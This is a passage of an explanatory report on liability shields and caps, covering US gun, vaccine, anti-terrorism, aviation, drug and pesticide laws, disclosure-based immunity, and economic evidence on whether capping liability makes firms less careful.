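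Victims who sue and lose can be ordered to pay the defendants' legal fees. After a gunman killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012, the parents of one victim, Jessica Ghawi, sued the companies that had sold the killer ammunition and other equipment. A judge dismissed the case and, under a Colorado law, ordered the parents to pay more than $200,000 of the sellers' legal fees.

Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School, also in 2012, did better by relying on the exception for illegal marketing. They argued that Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, had broken Connecticut's consumer protection law by advertising its rifle for military-style attacks on people. The state's highest court let the claim proceed in 2019. Remington had already been through one bankruptcy by then, and it entered another in 2020. In 2022, more than nine years after the shooting,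 its insurers agreed to pay nine families $73 million.

The Mexican government relied on the same exception in 2021, when it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor for billions of dollars over violence by drug cartels. It alleged that the manufacturers helped dealers break the law by continuing to supply shops that they knew were selling to traffickers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Kagan wrote that a company helps a crime only if it takes part and wants the crime to succeed, and that failing to police independent dealers is not enough. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and most of the manufacturers sold to distributors instead of directly to shops.

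After the decision, a victim can still use the exception if they can connect a company to a specific violation. New York and several other states have passed laws that require gun companies to take reasonable precautions, partly so that a violation will satisfy the exception. A federal appeals court upheld New York's law in July 2025.

### Who gets paid, how fast, and what comes to light

| Rules | Who can receive money | Who pays | Pain and suffering |
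|---|---|---|---|
| German product law, for products sold before 9 December 2026 | Anyone the product injures | The manufacturer, up to €85 million per defect without proof of fault | Yes, within the ceiling |
| New European directive | Any injured individual | The manufacturer, without a ceiling | If national law allows it |
| US vaccine fund | Vaccinated people, children exposed before birth and some people infected with polio | A tax on doses | Up to $250,000 |
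| PREP Act fund | People who received or used the product, and their survivors | Federal taxpayers | None |
| 2005 gun law | Only victims whose case fits an exception | The gun company or its insurers | If state law allows it |

The vaccine fund's main strength is the range of people it pays, but it has been slower than Congress hoped. The Act gives the officials who hear petitions 240 days to decide. In 2014 GAO found that most of the roughly 9,800 claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. One reason is that the law allows only eight of these officials, however many petitions arrive. Claims for injuries listed in the vaccine injury table tend to be quicker than those in which experts argue about causation. The fund therefore works fastest where scientists already understand the injury, while claims for a new kind of harm have to go through a process much closer to a trial.

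A fund also changes what the public learns. Vaccine manufacturers are not parties to the compensation proceedings, and petitioners have no automatic right to search their files. Congress partly made up for this in the 1986 Act by requiring doctors and manufacturers to report certain reactions to the government. Researchers can look for patterns in those reports, which include cases that nobody would have taken to court. The reports describe what happened to patients, but not what a company's staff knew or which safer designs they rejected.

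With guns, both sources of information are weak. Congress has denied the federal agency that orders recalls of dangerous consumer products any authority over guns, and since 2003 it has restricted the release of federal data tracing crime guns to shops. Mexico lost its case before it could demand any internal documents, because it lacked details that those documents might have supplied. Under the new European directive, by contrast, a plausible claim is enough to obtain a disclosure order. The Sandy Hook families did reach the exchange of evidence, and they refused to settle unless they could publish what they had found. Remington's insurers agreed, so the families won the right to release thousands of pages of the company's internal documents.

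## Which limits have depended on what a firm disclosed about safety?

The Sandy Hook families obtained Remington's documents only by suing, years after the shooting. Congress and some state legislatures have tried to get safety information earlier by limiting the liability of firms that give it to a regulator. What victims get from such a bargain depends largely on what happens when a firm lies or leaves something out.

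### Anti-terrorism technology

After September 11, companies that made bomb detectors or guarded stadiums worried that if their product or service failed to stop an attack, victims might sue them for far more than they were worth. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to develop and use anti-terrorism technology despite this risk. A federal purchasing rule, *50.203 General*, states the same purpose. The technology can be a device, a service or a set of procedures.

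A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with evidence that its technology works, and stronger evidence brings more protection. A one-page DHS guide describes three levels. A technology that has potential but needs more proof can get a liability cap for specified tests, for up to three years. One with proven effectiveness can get a "designation", which caps liability for whatever the seller deploys while the designation lasts. One that has worked consistently can also get a "certification" if DHS is highly confident that it will continue to work.

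Designation caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry. Suppose DHS requires $50 million of insurance for a scanner, and an attacker gets a bomb past it and causes $2 billion of harm. The seller owes at most $50 million and no punitive damages. According to PSPA's *Safety Act Designation*, a summary of the law, DHS interprets the Act as allowing victims to sue only the seller over the technology's failure, so they could not sue the company that made the scanner's sensors instead. The Act provides no public money for the other $1.95 billion.

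To get a certification, the seller must also carry out safety and hazard analyses and give them to DHS. Officials review the design and decide whether it will perform as intended and is safe to use. If they grant the certification, courts must presume that the seller has the government contractor defence, which defeats a claim completely. Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in submitting information to DHS. American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief* describes the result as a presumption that a court will dismiss the case.

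A seller whose analysis was careless but honest therefore keeps its immunity. Even proving fraud might not help victims much, because Congress wrote a fraud exception to the certification defence but not to the cap. Victims who defeated the defence might still recover no more than the required insurance. They would also have trouble proving the fraud, because DHS's regulations, *6 C.F.R. Part 25*, keep much of what it receives confidential, including liability estimates and insurance quotations. Victims would need a court's help to see the submission they wanted to challenge as fraudulent.

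DHS has approved many hundreds of applications, including one for the National Football League's guidelines on stadium security, but courts have had little chance to rule on how the protection works after an attack. The best-known dispute followed the shooting in Las Vegas on 1 October 2017, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel fired into the crowd at a music festival. Sixty people eventually died. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the festival ground, and DHS had certified the services of Contemporary Services Corporation, which guarded the festival. In July 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, seeking a ruling that the SAFETY Act protected it from their claims.

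MGM had not applied to DHS itself, but it argued that the security firm's protection extended to the firm's customers. The victims' lawyers replied that they blamed MGM for security at the hotel, where the gunman had stockpiled his rifles, and that the certified firm had guarded only the festival. PSPA's summary partly supports them, since it says a user of an approved technology remains responsible for its own negligence. The Act's definition of an act of terrorism also calls for a determination by the secretary of homeland security, who had not made one for the shooting. MGM settled for $800 million, nearly all of it from insurers, and no court decided the question. If MGM had been right, a company could have gained immunity through someone else's disclosure without making any of its own.

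### Small aircraft

American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1979 and 1,300 in 1993, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). By then, Cessna had stopped making piston-engined aircraft and Piper had gone into bankruptcy. The industry blamed lawsuits, which could involve aircraft that were decades old.

Congress responded with the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, which bars claims against the manufacturer of a small aircraft over an accident that happens more than 18 years after the aircraft was first delivered. The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying a scheduled passenger service. A replacement part has its own 18-year period, so a family could still sue over a five-year-old propeller on a 30-year-old plane.

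A manufacturer loses this protection if it knowingly misrepresented, concealed or withheld required safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This applies to information required for the original approval of the design and to the reports that manufacturers owe while the aircraft remains in use. The information must be material to how the aircraft flies or is maintained, and it must be causally connected to the injury. A court can decide whether the manufacturer withheld the information, and the Act does not require the FAA to have found any wrongdoing first.

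The exception is difficult for families to use because they must set out the specific facts of the concealment when they sue, before they can demand the company's files. A family that suspects that a fuel pump fails in hot weather, and that the manufacturer knew, would have to identify what the manufacturer failed to tell the FAA, perhaps from accident records, maintenance bulletins or documents from an earlier case. An earlier version of the bill, *S. 1458*, would also have required "clear and convincing evidence" of concealment, but the final Act requires only that the claimant prove it. Plaintiffs have made some use of the exception. In 1996 a federal judge in Wyoming dismissed a claim against Mitsubishi, then reinstated it when the plaintiff produced more evidence that the company had misled the FAA.

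People who were not aboard the aircraft do not need the exception, because the 18-year limit does not apply to them. If a 25-year-old plane with a faulty design crashes into a house, killing the pilot, a friend in the passenger seat and a woman in her kitchen, the woman's family can sue the manufacturer under ordinary state law. The other two families can sue only if they can prove concealment or rely on a newer part or a written warranty. The Act therefore bars claims for some third parties, such as the friend, who had no contract with the manufacturer, but not for people who had nothing to do with the flight or for patients on medical flights, who have little choice about the aircraft. This fits the reasoning that won bystanders their claims against carmakers in the 1960s, since bystanders, unlike a pilot, have no chance to ask how old a plane is.

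The exemption cost the industry little, because people on the ground are a small share of those who die in light aircraft accidents. A cap with the same exemption would give much less protection to a nuclear plant, or to an AI developer whose worst failures might mostly hurt bystanders.

### Michigan's drug law

In 1995 Michigan gave drug companies more protection than any other state had. A company was not liable for injuries caused by a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it, and the drug and its label complied with that approval when they left the company. Supporters argued that lawsuits discouraged research and raised insurance premiums, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), an account by state Senate staff.

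To win approval for a drug, a company gives the FDA the results of its tests on animals and people, and the agency continues to monitor safety afterwards. On paper, Michigan withdrew the company's immunity from lawsuits if it had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that federal law required and the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval had it known the truth. The company also lost its immunity if it bribed an FDA official to get or keep approval, or sold the drug after the agency had ordered it off the market.

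The US Supreme Court undermined this arrangement six years later in a case about bone screws. The FDA had twice refused to clear a device made by AcroMed for spinal surgery. In December 1985 AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, split the device into its parts, renamed them and asked to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA agreed within three months. Patients who later had the screws put in their spines said that the stated purpose was a lie, without which the screws would never have reached the market. More than 2,000 lawsuits over the devices followed.

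In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that patients who said bone screws had injured them could not sue Buckman, the manufacturer's consultant, for defrauding the FDA. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that Congress had empowered the FDA to investigate and punish fraud itself, and that the agency had to balance this against other aims, such as getting useful devices to patients quickly. If juries in fifty states could decide that a company had told the FDA too little, he argued, companies would flood the agency with information it did not want. Justice Stevens agreed with the result only because the FDA knew about the allegations and had left the screws on the market. He objected that the majority's reasoning would leave people injured through fraud on an agency without a remedy, even where a lawsuit could do the agency no harm.

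Drug companies soon used *Buckman* to defend an immunity law, though the case had not involved one. Julia Garcia took a painkiller called Duract in 1997, the year the FDA approved it. Her liver failed and she needed a transplant. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, held that a victim could not ask a court to find that a company had deceived the FDA. The law's exception for fraud or bribery would apply only if the federal government itself had found either one, and Garcia had no such finding.

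She argued that if the exception was invalid, the immunity should be too. The court disagreed. Under a general Michigan statute, courts keep the valid parts of a law when they strike down the rest, and the judges thought the legislature would have preferred a broader immunity to none. Drug companies therefore kept their immunity even though victims had lost most of the exception to it.

The courts did not let victims avoid the problem by framing their claims differently. A woman who had taken the psoriasis drug Raptiva argued that its maker, Genentech, had failed to send the FDA updated safety information, so the drug no longer complied with its approval. Justia's *Marsh v. Genetech Inc* (2012) reports that the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her claim.

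Another appeals court, the Second Circuit, read *Buckman* much more narrowly in *Desiano v. Warner–Lambert & Co* (2006), where Michigan patients said the diabetes drug Rezulin had injured them. Judge Calabresi pointed out that they were suing over a dangerous drug, as people had done long before the FDA existed. Fraud came into the case only because the company had raised its FDA approval as a defence. He also doubted that the exception would lead companies to send the FDA too much paperwork, because juries in most states could already hear evidence about what a company had told the agency, which gave companies the same reason to over-report.

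The Supreme Court split four to four in the Rezulin case in 2008, which left the lower court's decision standing but set no precedent for other courts. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, later sided with the Sixth Circuit over a similar Texas law (discussed in Eastern District of Louisiana, 2021). A Michigan patient's chance of proving fraud therefore depended on which federal court heard the claim.

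Most Michigan patients' claims now depended on whether the FDA had made a finding of fraud, and they could not compel it to make one. The Department of Justice explained to the Supreme Court in *Warner-Lambert Co. LLC v. Kent* that anyone who believes a company has defrauded the FDA may petition the agency, but private citizens cannot enforce the federal drug law themselves. Critics of the immunity told Michigan legislators that agencies had a reason to avoid such cases, because a fraud conviction would shut a company out of Medicare and Medicaid, and patients in those programmes might lose access to its other drugs.

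Men elsewhere who said they had grown breasts after taking the antipsychotic Risperdal shared in settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but courts dismissed the claims of Michigan men under the state's immunity law. The law also applied to the state's own claims. Michigan's attorney general tried to recover about $20 million from Merck, alleging that it had misrepresented the safety of the painkiller Vioxx to the state's Medicaid programme, but a state appeals court barred the claim in 2011 because the FDA had approved the drug.

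Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a repeal of Michigan's shield law for drug companies in December 2023, and it took effect the following February. The repeal allowed injury claims that the other 49 states already permitted, according to the Michigan Governor's Office's *Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (2023). It did not revive claims for earlier injuries, and drug companies kept a weaker form of protection. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Pharma Shield Law Furthers Debate on FDA Preemption* notes that Michigan courts still presume a manufacturer is not liable if the relevant part of its product met government rules. Victims can now try to rebut that presumption with any evidence that the drug was unsafe, without proving that anyone lied.

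### Pesticide labels

Pesticide companies have a narrower protection, which covers only claims about warnings. Before selling a pesticide, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), submitting the formula, test results, information on possible harmful effects and a proposed label. The EPA approves the label if it has the necessary warnings and is not misleading. The company must report any new information about harm and can face civil and criminal penalties if it doesn't. Congress has forbidden states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

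John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA had repeatedly found Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning. Monsanto could not lawfully add one without the agency's approval, so a state could not make it pay for leaving one out.

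Before the ruling, Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, and roughly 69,000 were pending, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). Victims can still bring other claims, for example that the product was defective, but failure to warn had been their most successful argument.

Durnell worried about dangers that come to light after the EPA has approved a label. Kavanaugh answered that the company must report them, that the EPA can demand more data or a new label, and that anyone can petition the agency and go to court if it refuses. Those powers may protect future users, but they don't help someone who is already ill, since a fine goes to the government and a new warning comes too late. The ban on different state requirements also has no written exception for a company that hid information from the EPA. The justices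 did not have to decide such a case, but a victim who alleged concealment would probably have to overcome *Buckman* as well.

Justice Jackson argued in dissent that an approved label can still break federal law. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup product's label, which did not warn that the container could leak. It soon decided that the label was inadequate and fined Monsanto for using it. Jackson reasoned that if approval did not protect Monsanto from the EPA, it should not protect the company from a state claim that applied the same standard. The government's lawyer had told the Court that the EPA does not bring such cases, but the fine appears to contradict that.

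Jackson also argued that lawsuits force information into the open. Documents from earlier Roundup lawsuits indicated that Monsanto employees had secretly helped write a widely cited review, published in 2000, that found glyphosate safe. The journal retracted the review in 2025. The public learned of the employees' involvement through litigation rather than the registration process, though it does not prove that glyphosate causes cancer or that the EPA would have decided differently.

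Manufacturers had also asked legislatures for protection. In 2025 North Dakota and Georgia passed laws under which a label approved by the EPA generally satisfies the duty to warn, while similar bills in Iowa, Missouri and Tennessee stalled. Some versions had an exception for companies that knowingly hid health risks from the EPA. *Durnell* now gives manufacturers much of the protection they sought in every state, without that exception. Representatives Chellie Pingree and Thomas Massie introduced a bill to reverse the ruling, but The Regulatory Review expected it not to pass.

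### Can victims enforce a duty to be honest?

Each of these laws relies on a regulator to receive the information and check it. They differ in what a victim can do if the information was false:

| Protection | What the firm discloses | How a victim can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act certification | Evidence of effectiveness and safety analyses, to DHS | Prove fraud or wilful misconduct in the submission |
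| 1994 aviation Act | Required safety information, to the FAA | Prove knowing concealment connected with the injury |
| Michigan's drug immunity, after *Garcia* | Test results and safety reports, to the FDA | Point to a federal finding of fraud or bribery |
| Pesticide labels | Test results and reports of harm, to the EPA | No written exception for concealment |

Michigan's exception failed mainly because a state had written it. *Buckman* rests on the idea that Congress wanted only the federal government to police fraud on the FDA. Congress can choose otherwise, as it did in the aviation Act and in the vaccine law, which exposes a manufacturer to punitive damages if it wrongfully withholds safety information. A state that grants immunity in return for disclosure to a federal agency risks having judges strike out the condition and leave the immunity. It could guard against this by providing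 that the immunity ends if the condition is struck out, or by having firms disclose to a state agency instead.

The wording of the condition matters almost as much. Michigan required proof that the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval if it had known the truth, which meant reconstructing a decision officials never made. Under the aviation Act, a family has to show only that the hidden information was important and was causally linked to the crash. Courts regularly decide such questions about aircraft.

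Even a well-drafted condition may not deter a firm that expects to get away with concealment. Suppose a manufacturer discovers a fault that will do $100 million of harm. If it tells the regulator, it keeps its immunity but loses $30 million in sales. If it says nothing, it will owe $100 million, but only if victims can prove what it hid. Leaving aside fines and prosecution, silence is cheaper on average if victims have less than a 30% chance of proving it. If the firm loses its immunity only when an agency officially finds that it hid the fault, and agencies do so in only 2% of such cases, the expected cost of silence is $2 million.

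Legislators could raise *p* by giving victims earlier access to the evidence. The new European product rules let a court order disclosure once a claim is plausible, whereas under the aviation Act, a family must describe the concealment before seeing the files. The drawback, as Rehnquist noted, is that a firm may send the regulator everything it has if it cannot predict whether a court will later call its disclosure complete. The important warning may then be hard to find among tens of thousands of pages.

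None of these exceptions deals well with a firm that never looked for the danger. A firm cannot knowingly conceal a test result that does not exist, so a condition that punishes only concealment gives it a reason not to run tests that might reveal a danger. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring specific tests, as the EPA does when it requires evidence about whether a pesticide could cause cancer, but they can do this only for dangers they already know to ask about.

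## Does a cap make a firm less careful?

A firm that hides a danger from its regulator may still work hard to prevent an accident if one would cost it enough. A cap reduces that cost, so it may also make the firm less careful. Judge McMillan and Chief Justice Burger disagreed about whether the cap on nuclear liability would have this effect, but neither had measurements. Economists have since worked out when, in theory, a limit on liability weakens precautions, and they have tested the idea in studies of oil wells, factories, light aircraft and hospitals.

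### What the firm stands to lose

The standard analysis is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It considers people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. A statutory cap has the same effect on a firm that could pay more than the cap.

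Suppose a project could do $10 billion of harm to third parties in a given year. The chance of this is 2% if the firm spends nothing on care, 1% if it spends $40 million, and 0.5% if it spends $80 million. Under strict liability, the firm's expected cost is its spending on care plus the chance of an accident multiplied by what it would then have to pay:

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected cost with no cap | With a $5 billion cap | With a $1 billion cap |
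|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $200 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| $40 million | 1% | $140 million | $90 million | $50 million |
| $80 million | 0.5% | $130 million | $105 million | $85 million |

A firm that can pay the whole $10 billion and wants only to minimize its average cost spends $80 million without a cap, $40 million with a $5 billion cap, and nothing with a $1 billion cap.

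The second $40 million spent on care cuts the chance of an accident by half a percentage point. That saves the firm $50 million on average if it would owe $10 billion for an accident, but only $25 million if it would owe $5 billion. In this example, the firm would not spend the second $40 million if the cap were below $8 billion, or the first $40 million if the cap were below $4 billion.

The $1 billion cap saves the firm an average of $110 million a year but costs victims an average of $180 million, because they now face a 2% chance of bearing $9 billion themselves. The $70 million difference is waste from accidents that would have been cheaper to prevent.

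The firm chooses the spending on care, *x*, that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *m*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *m* is the smallest of the harm (*H*), what the firm can pay (*A*) and the cap (*C*). A cap higher than *A* therefore does not change the firm's behaviour, because bankruptcy already limits what it pays to *A*.

Under negligence, by contrast, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Suppose courts regard spending $80 million as reasonable care. A firm that spends that much has a total cost of $80 million whatever the cap. With a $5 billion cap, this is cheaper than spending $40 million on care, which brings the expected total cost to $90 million, or spending nothing, which brings it to $100 million. With a $1 billion cap, the expected cost of spending nothing falls to $20 million, so the firm ignores the standard and saves $60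 million.

For any cap between $4 billion and $8 billion, then, a firm spends twice as much on care under negligence as under strict liability. Shavell explains that taking reasonable care removes a firm's liability altogether under negligence, but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is. Negligence also leaves victims with nothing from the firm if a careful project goes wrong. In the example, this means the firm can ignore an average of $50 million of harm a year.

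Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if precautions cost money. A firm bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on safety to its victims anyway, so the risk of bankruptcy makes precautions slightly cheaper. This makes hardly any difference when the chance of an accident is 2% or less.

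Burger's point, that a meltdown might ruin a utility whatever it owed its neighbours, matters more. If the accident would also destroy $4 billion of the firm's own property and business, a firm with a $1 billion cap has $5 billion at stake, so it spends $40 million on care instead of nothing, which restores half of the lost spending. That protection is weaker when the damage happens away from the firm's own plant and the firm can carry on.

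### A cap that a firm has to earn

Suppose a legislature offers the $1 billion cap only to firms that file a safety report. The report costs $1 million and nobody checks it. A firm that could pay $10 billion files the report, spends nothing on care and expects to pay $21 million in all. The condition adds a small cost, but the cap still removes the firm's reason to be careful.

The result changes if the firm gets the cap only after an inspector verifies that it spent $80 million on care. The firm accepts this offer and takes full care, because doing so costs it $85 million on average, compared with $130 million without the cap. A firm worth only $1 billion would decline the same offer. Bankruptcy already limits its loss to $1 billion, so being careless costs it $20 million on average, compared with $85 million under the offer.

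A firm between these two extremes gives the most interesting result:

| What the firm can pay | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Spends nothing on care, expected cost $20 million | Refuses and still spends nothing |
| $6 billion | Spends $40 million on care, expected cost $100 million | Accepts and spends $80 million, expected cost $85 million |
| $10 billion | Spends $80 million on care, expected cost $130 million | Accepts and still spends $80 million, expected cost $85 million |

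The offer makes only the $6 billion firm safer. In general, firms accept if they can pay more than about $4.5 billion, but those that can pay more than $8 billion would have taken full care anyway. For these richest firms, the cap only reduces what they pay victims.

Even the $6 billion firm's victims do not clearly gain. An accident becomes half as likely, but victims receive $1 billion instead of $6 billion if one happens, so their average unpaid loss rises from $40 million to $45 million a year. A conditional cap can therefore make a firm more careful than full liability would and still leave victims slightly worse off financially, though fewer people are hurt.

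### Insurance and regulation

A firm has little reason to insure against harm it cannot pay for. For the firm worth $1 billion, insurance covering the whole $10 billion would cost at least $50 million a year, even if the firm took full care. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Shavell showed that a firm concerned only with its average cost never chooses to buy such a policy. A firm that dislikes risk might buy one if it had enough assets to protect.

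If the law requires the firm to buy full cover, the effect depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. An insurer that can observe them charges $200 million, $100 million or $50 million, depending on how much the firm spends on care. The firm then faces the same costs as in the "no cap" column and spends $80 million, even though it is worth only $1 billion.

If the insurer cannot observe the firm's precautions, the firm gets no discount for taking them, so it spends nothing on care and the insurer has to charge $200 million a year. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them worse than it would have with its own $200 million at risk. Compulsory insurance still does some good, because a firm that has to pay the $200 million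 premium will abandon a project that is not worth it.

Insurance that stops at the cap does much less to make a firm careful. With a $1 billion cap, an insurer charges a careless firm $20 million and a careful one $5 million, and no firm will spend $80 million on precautions to save $15 million in premiums. Better inspection by the insurer does not help, because the insurer's loss also stops at the cap. Laws such as the SAFETY Act, which sets a seller's cap at the amount of insurance the seller must carry, have this weakness.

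A regulator can instead order the firm to spend the $80 million, which works whether the firm is rich or poor. But Shavell cautioned that the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and that a firm that follows the rules does not pay for the risk that remains. Suppose the project would earn $100 million a year before safety costs. Care and the remaining harm together cost $130 million, so the project should not go ahead. The firm worth $1 billion proceeds anyway, because it expects to pay only $85 million.

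Another option is to admit only firms with enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, accepts that this can improve safety but warns that it may shut out firms that ought to operate. His earlier article describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of harm but does only $100,000 on average. A rule requiring $2 million of assets would exclude owners who would willingly have paid the $100,000.

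### Texas oil wells

Texas has tried something close to compulsory insurance. Thousands of small companies pump oil there, and before 2002 many could go bankrupt and leave the state with an unplugged "orphan" well. A law passed in June 2001 required every operator to post a bond, under which an outside company promises to pay if the operator doesn't. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the bond's price depended partly on the operator's safety record, so the bond issuers could observe at least some of the care operators took.

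Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, and operators could not change them, so Boomhower could compare similar companies with and without bonds in the same month.

Many of the smallest companies left the industry. According to Boomhower's online appendix, about 15% of operators that were already producing before 1997 left in the year the rule took effect, up from 9% the year before. In the smallest fifth, the figure rose from 16.5% to 28%, while in the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. Companies that went out of business abandoned about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month after it.

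Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23% per lease. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in neighbouring Louisiana. Little output was lost. Production by the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5%, and larger companies with better records took over most of that production.

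Some of this improvement came from the worst companies leaving rather than from more careful drilling. The theory predicts such exits when firms must start paying for their own risk. The orphan well and violation figures are more convincing than the blowout figure, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies and had to use statewide totals.

The Texas law ended a limit on liability that bankruptcy had created, so it supports the view that such a limit encourages carelessness. But the harms were smaller and more frequent than nuclear accidents. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A company selling bonds could learn from thousands of earlier wells, but it would have no such record for a disaster that had never happened.

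Bonds have not solved the problem either. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks sales of oil and gas wells across the United States. Low-earning wells are especially likely to be sold to companies with lower revenue. Wells that are sold produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. A large company can in effect cap its own liability by selling its liabilities to a company that cannot pay them.

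The bonds and other guarantees that states require are often too small to prevent this, according to the Ford School's *Large profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*. The cost of plugging and cleaning up Texas's orphan wells has reached a record $202 million, partly because the wells are deeper and more expensive to plug, according to Cowan (2026) in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*.

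### Parent companies and pollution

A firm can also limit its losses by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only what it invested. In parts of the United States, federal appeals courts weakened that protection when they applied the federal law on toxic waste. They made a parent pay to clean up a subsidiary's site if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some places, if it merely could have controlled it. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected those tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* and held that a parent had to pay only if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the subsidiary's separate legal status.

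The decision gave parent companies new protection in some states and changed little in the rest, where courts had already used a narrow rule. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants' reported toxic emissions in the two groups of states from 1994 to 2003. The data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The study compared plants with others that had the same parent and with others that used the same chemicals.

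In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic material into the ground than other plants. They also changed their production processes to reduce pollution 15% to 17% less often. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency, where a parent's protection was most likely to matter.

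Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring what a statutory cap would do. Large companies gained a limit on liability, the harm fell mainly on outsiders, and precautions declined. The size of the effect is harder to apply to other industries. Other environmental rules were still in force, and parent companies still stood to lose the subsidiary, so a cap in an industry with little regulation might do more damage. Dumping waste is also a routine decision that managers can adjust each year, and a company might treat the risk of a single catastrophe differently.

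A study described in Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* found a larger difference, with each extra layer in a company's structure associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because companies with dirtier plants may choose to put more layers between those plants and the parent.

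### Light aircraft

The 18-year limit in the 1994 aviation Act let economists test whether pilots and owners take more care when they can no longer claim compensation from the manufacturer after a crash. Normally a change in the law also affects the manufacturer's precautions, which makes the two effects hard to separate. But a manufacturer can do little to change a plane it designed and sold 18 years ago.

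Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, therefore looked at what happened as aircraft passed the age limit. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's post on the blog Marginal Revolution, reports that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%. The paper's 2008 draft sampled 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. People flew the exempted planes less often, and less often at night. They were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

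This is good evidence that a limit on liability can make users more careful, but it does not show that a limit is safe for everyone else. The comparison holds the manufacturer's precautions constant, so it cannot show whether a manufacturer that expects to escape lawsuits after 18 years builds its next model less carefully. People on the ground can do little to protect themselves from a crash, and the Act left their right to sue intact.

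Liability can also reduce safety by making new products expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that light aircraft manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, cutting sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people built their own planes, which crash more often.

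If that is right, a cap could save lives by getting safer models into use sooner. But a recession and high interest rates also made the early 1980s a bad time to sell aeroplanes, so lawsuits may not be entirely to blame. The argument also applies only where the new product is safer than the one it replaces, so it does not cover a new technology that brings a new kind of danger.

### Hospitals

Malpractice law offers the largest body of evidence, because American states have capped damages at different times. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied caps on noneconomic damages. Their five states were Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. (The Illinois cap was the one that the state's highest court struck down in *Lebron*.)

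One study tracked patient safety indicators, a federal agency's measures of mishaps in hospital, before and after states introduced liability caps, and compared the changes with those in other states. Preventable mishaps became more common in the states that introduced caps. The published result covers certain non-fatal events, and the study found no clear effect on deaths.

Most other research has found less harm. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally reduced claims and health spending without harming patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, though the association did not have to endorse the conclusions.

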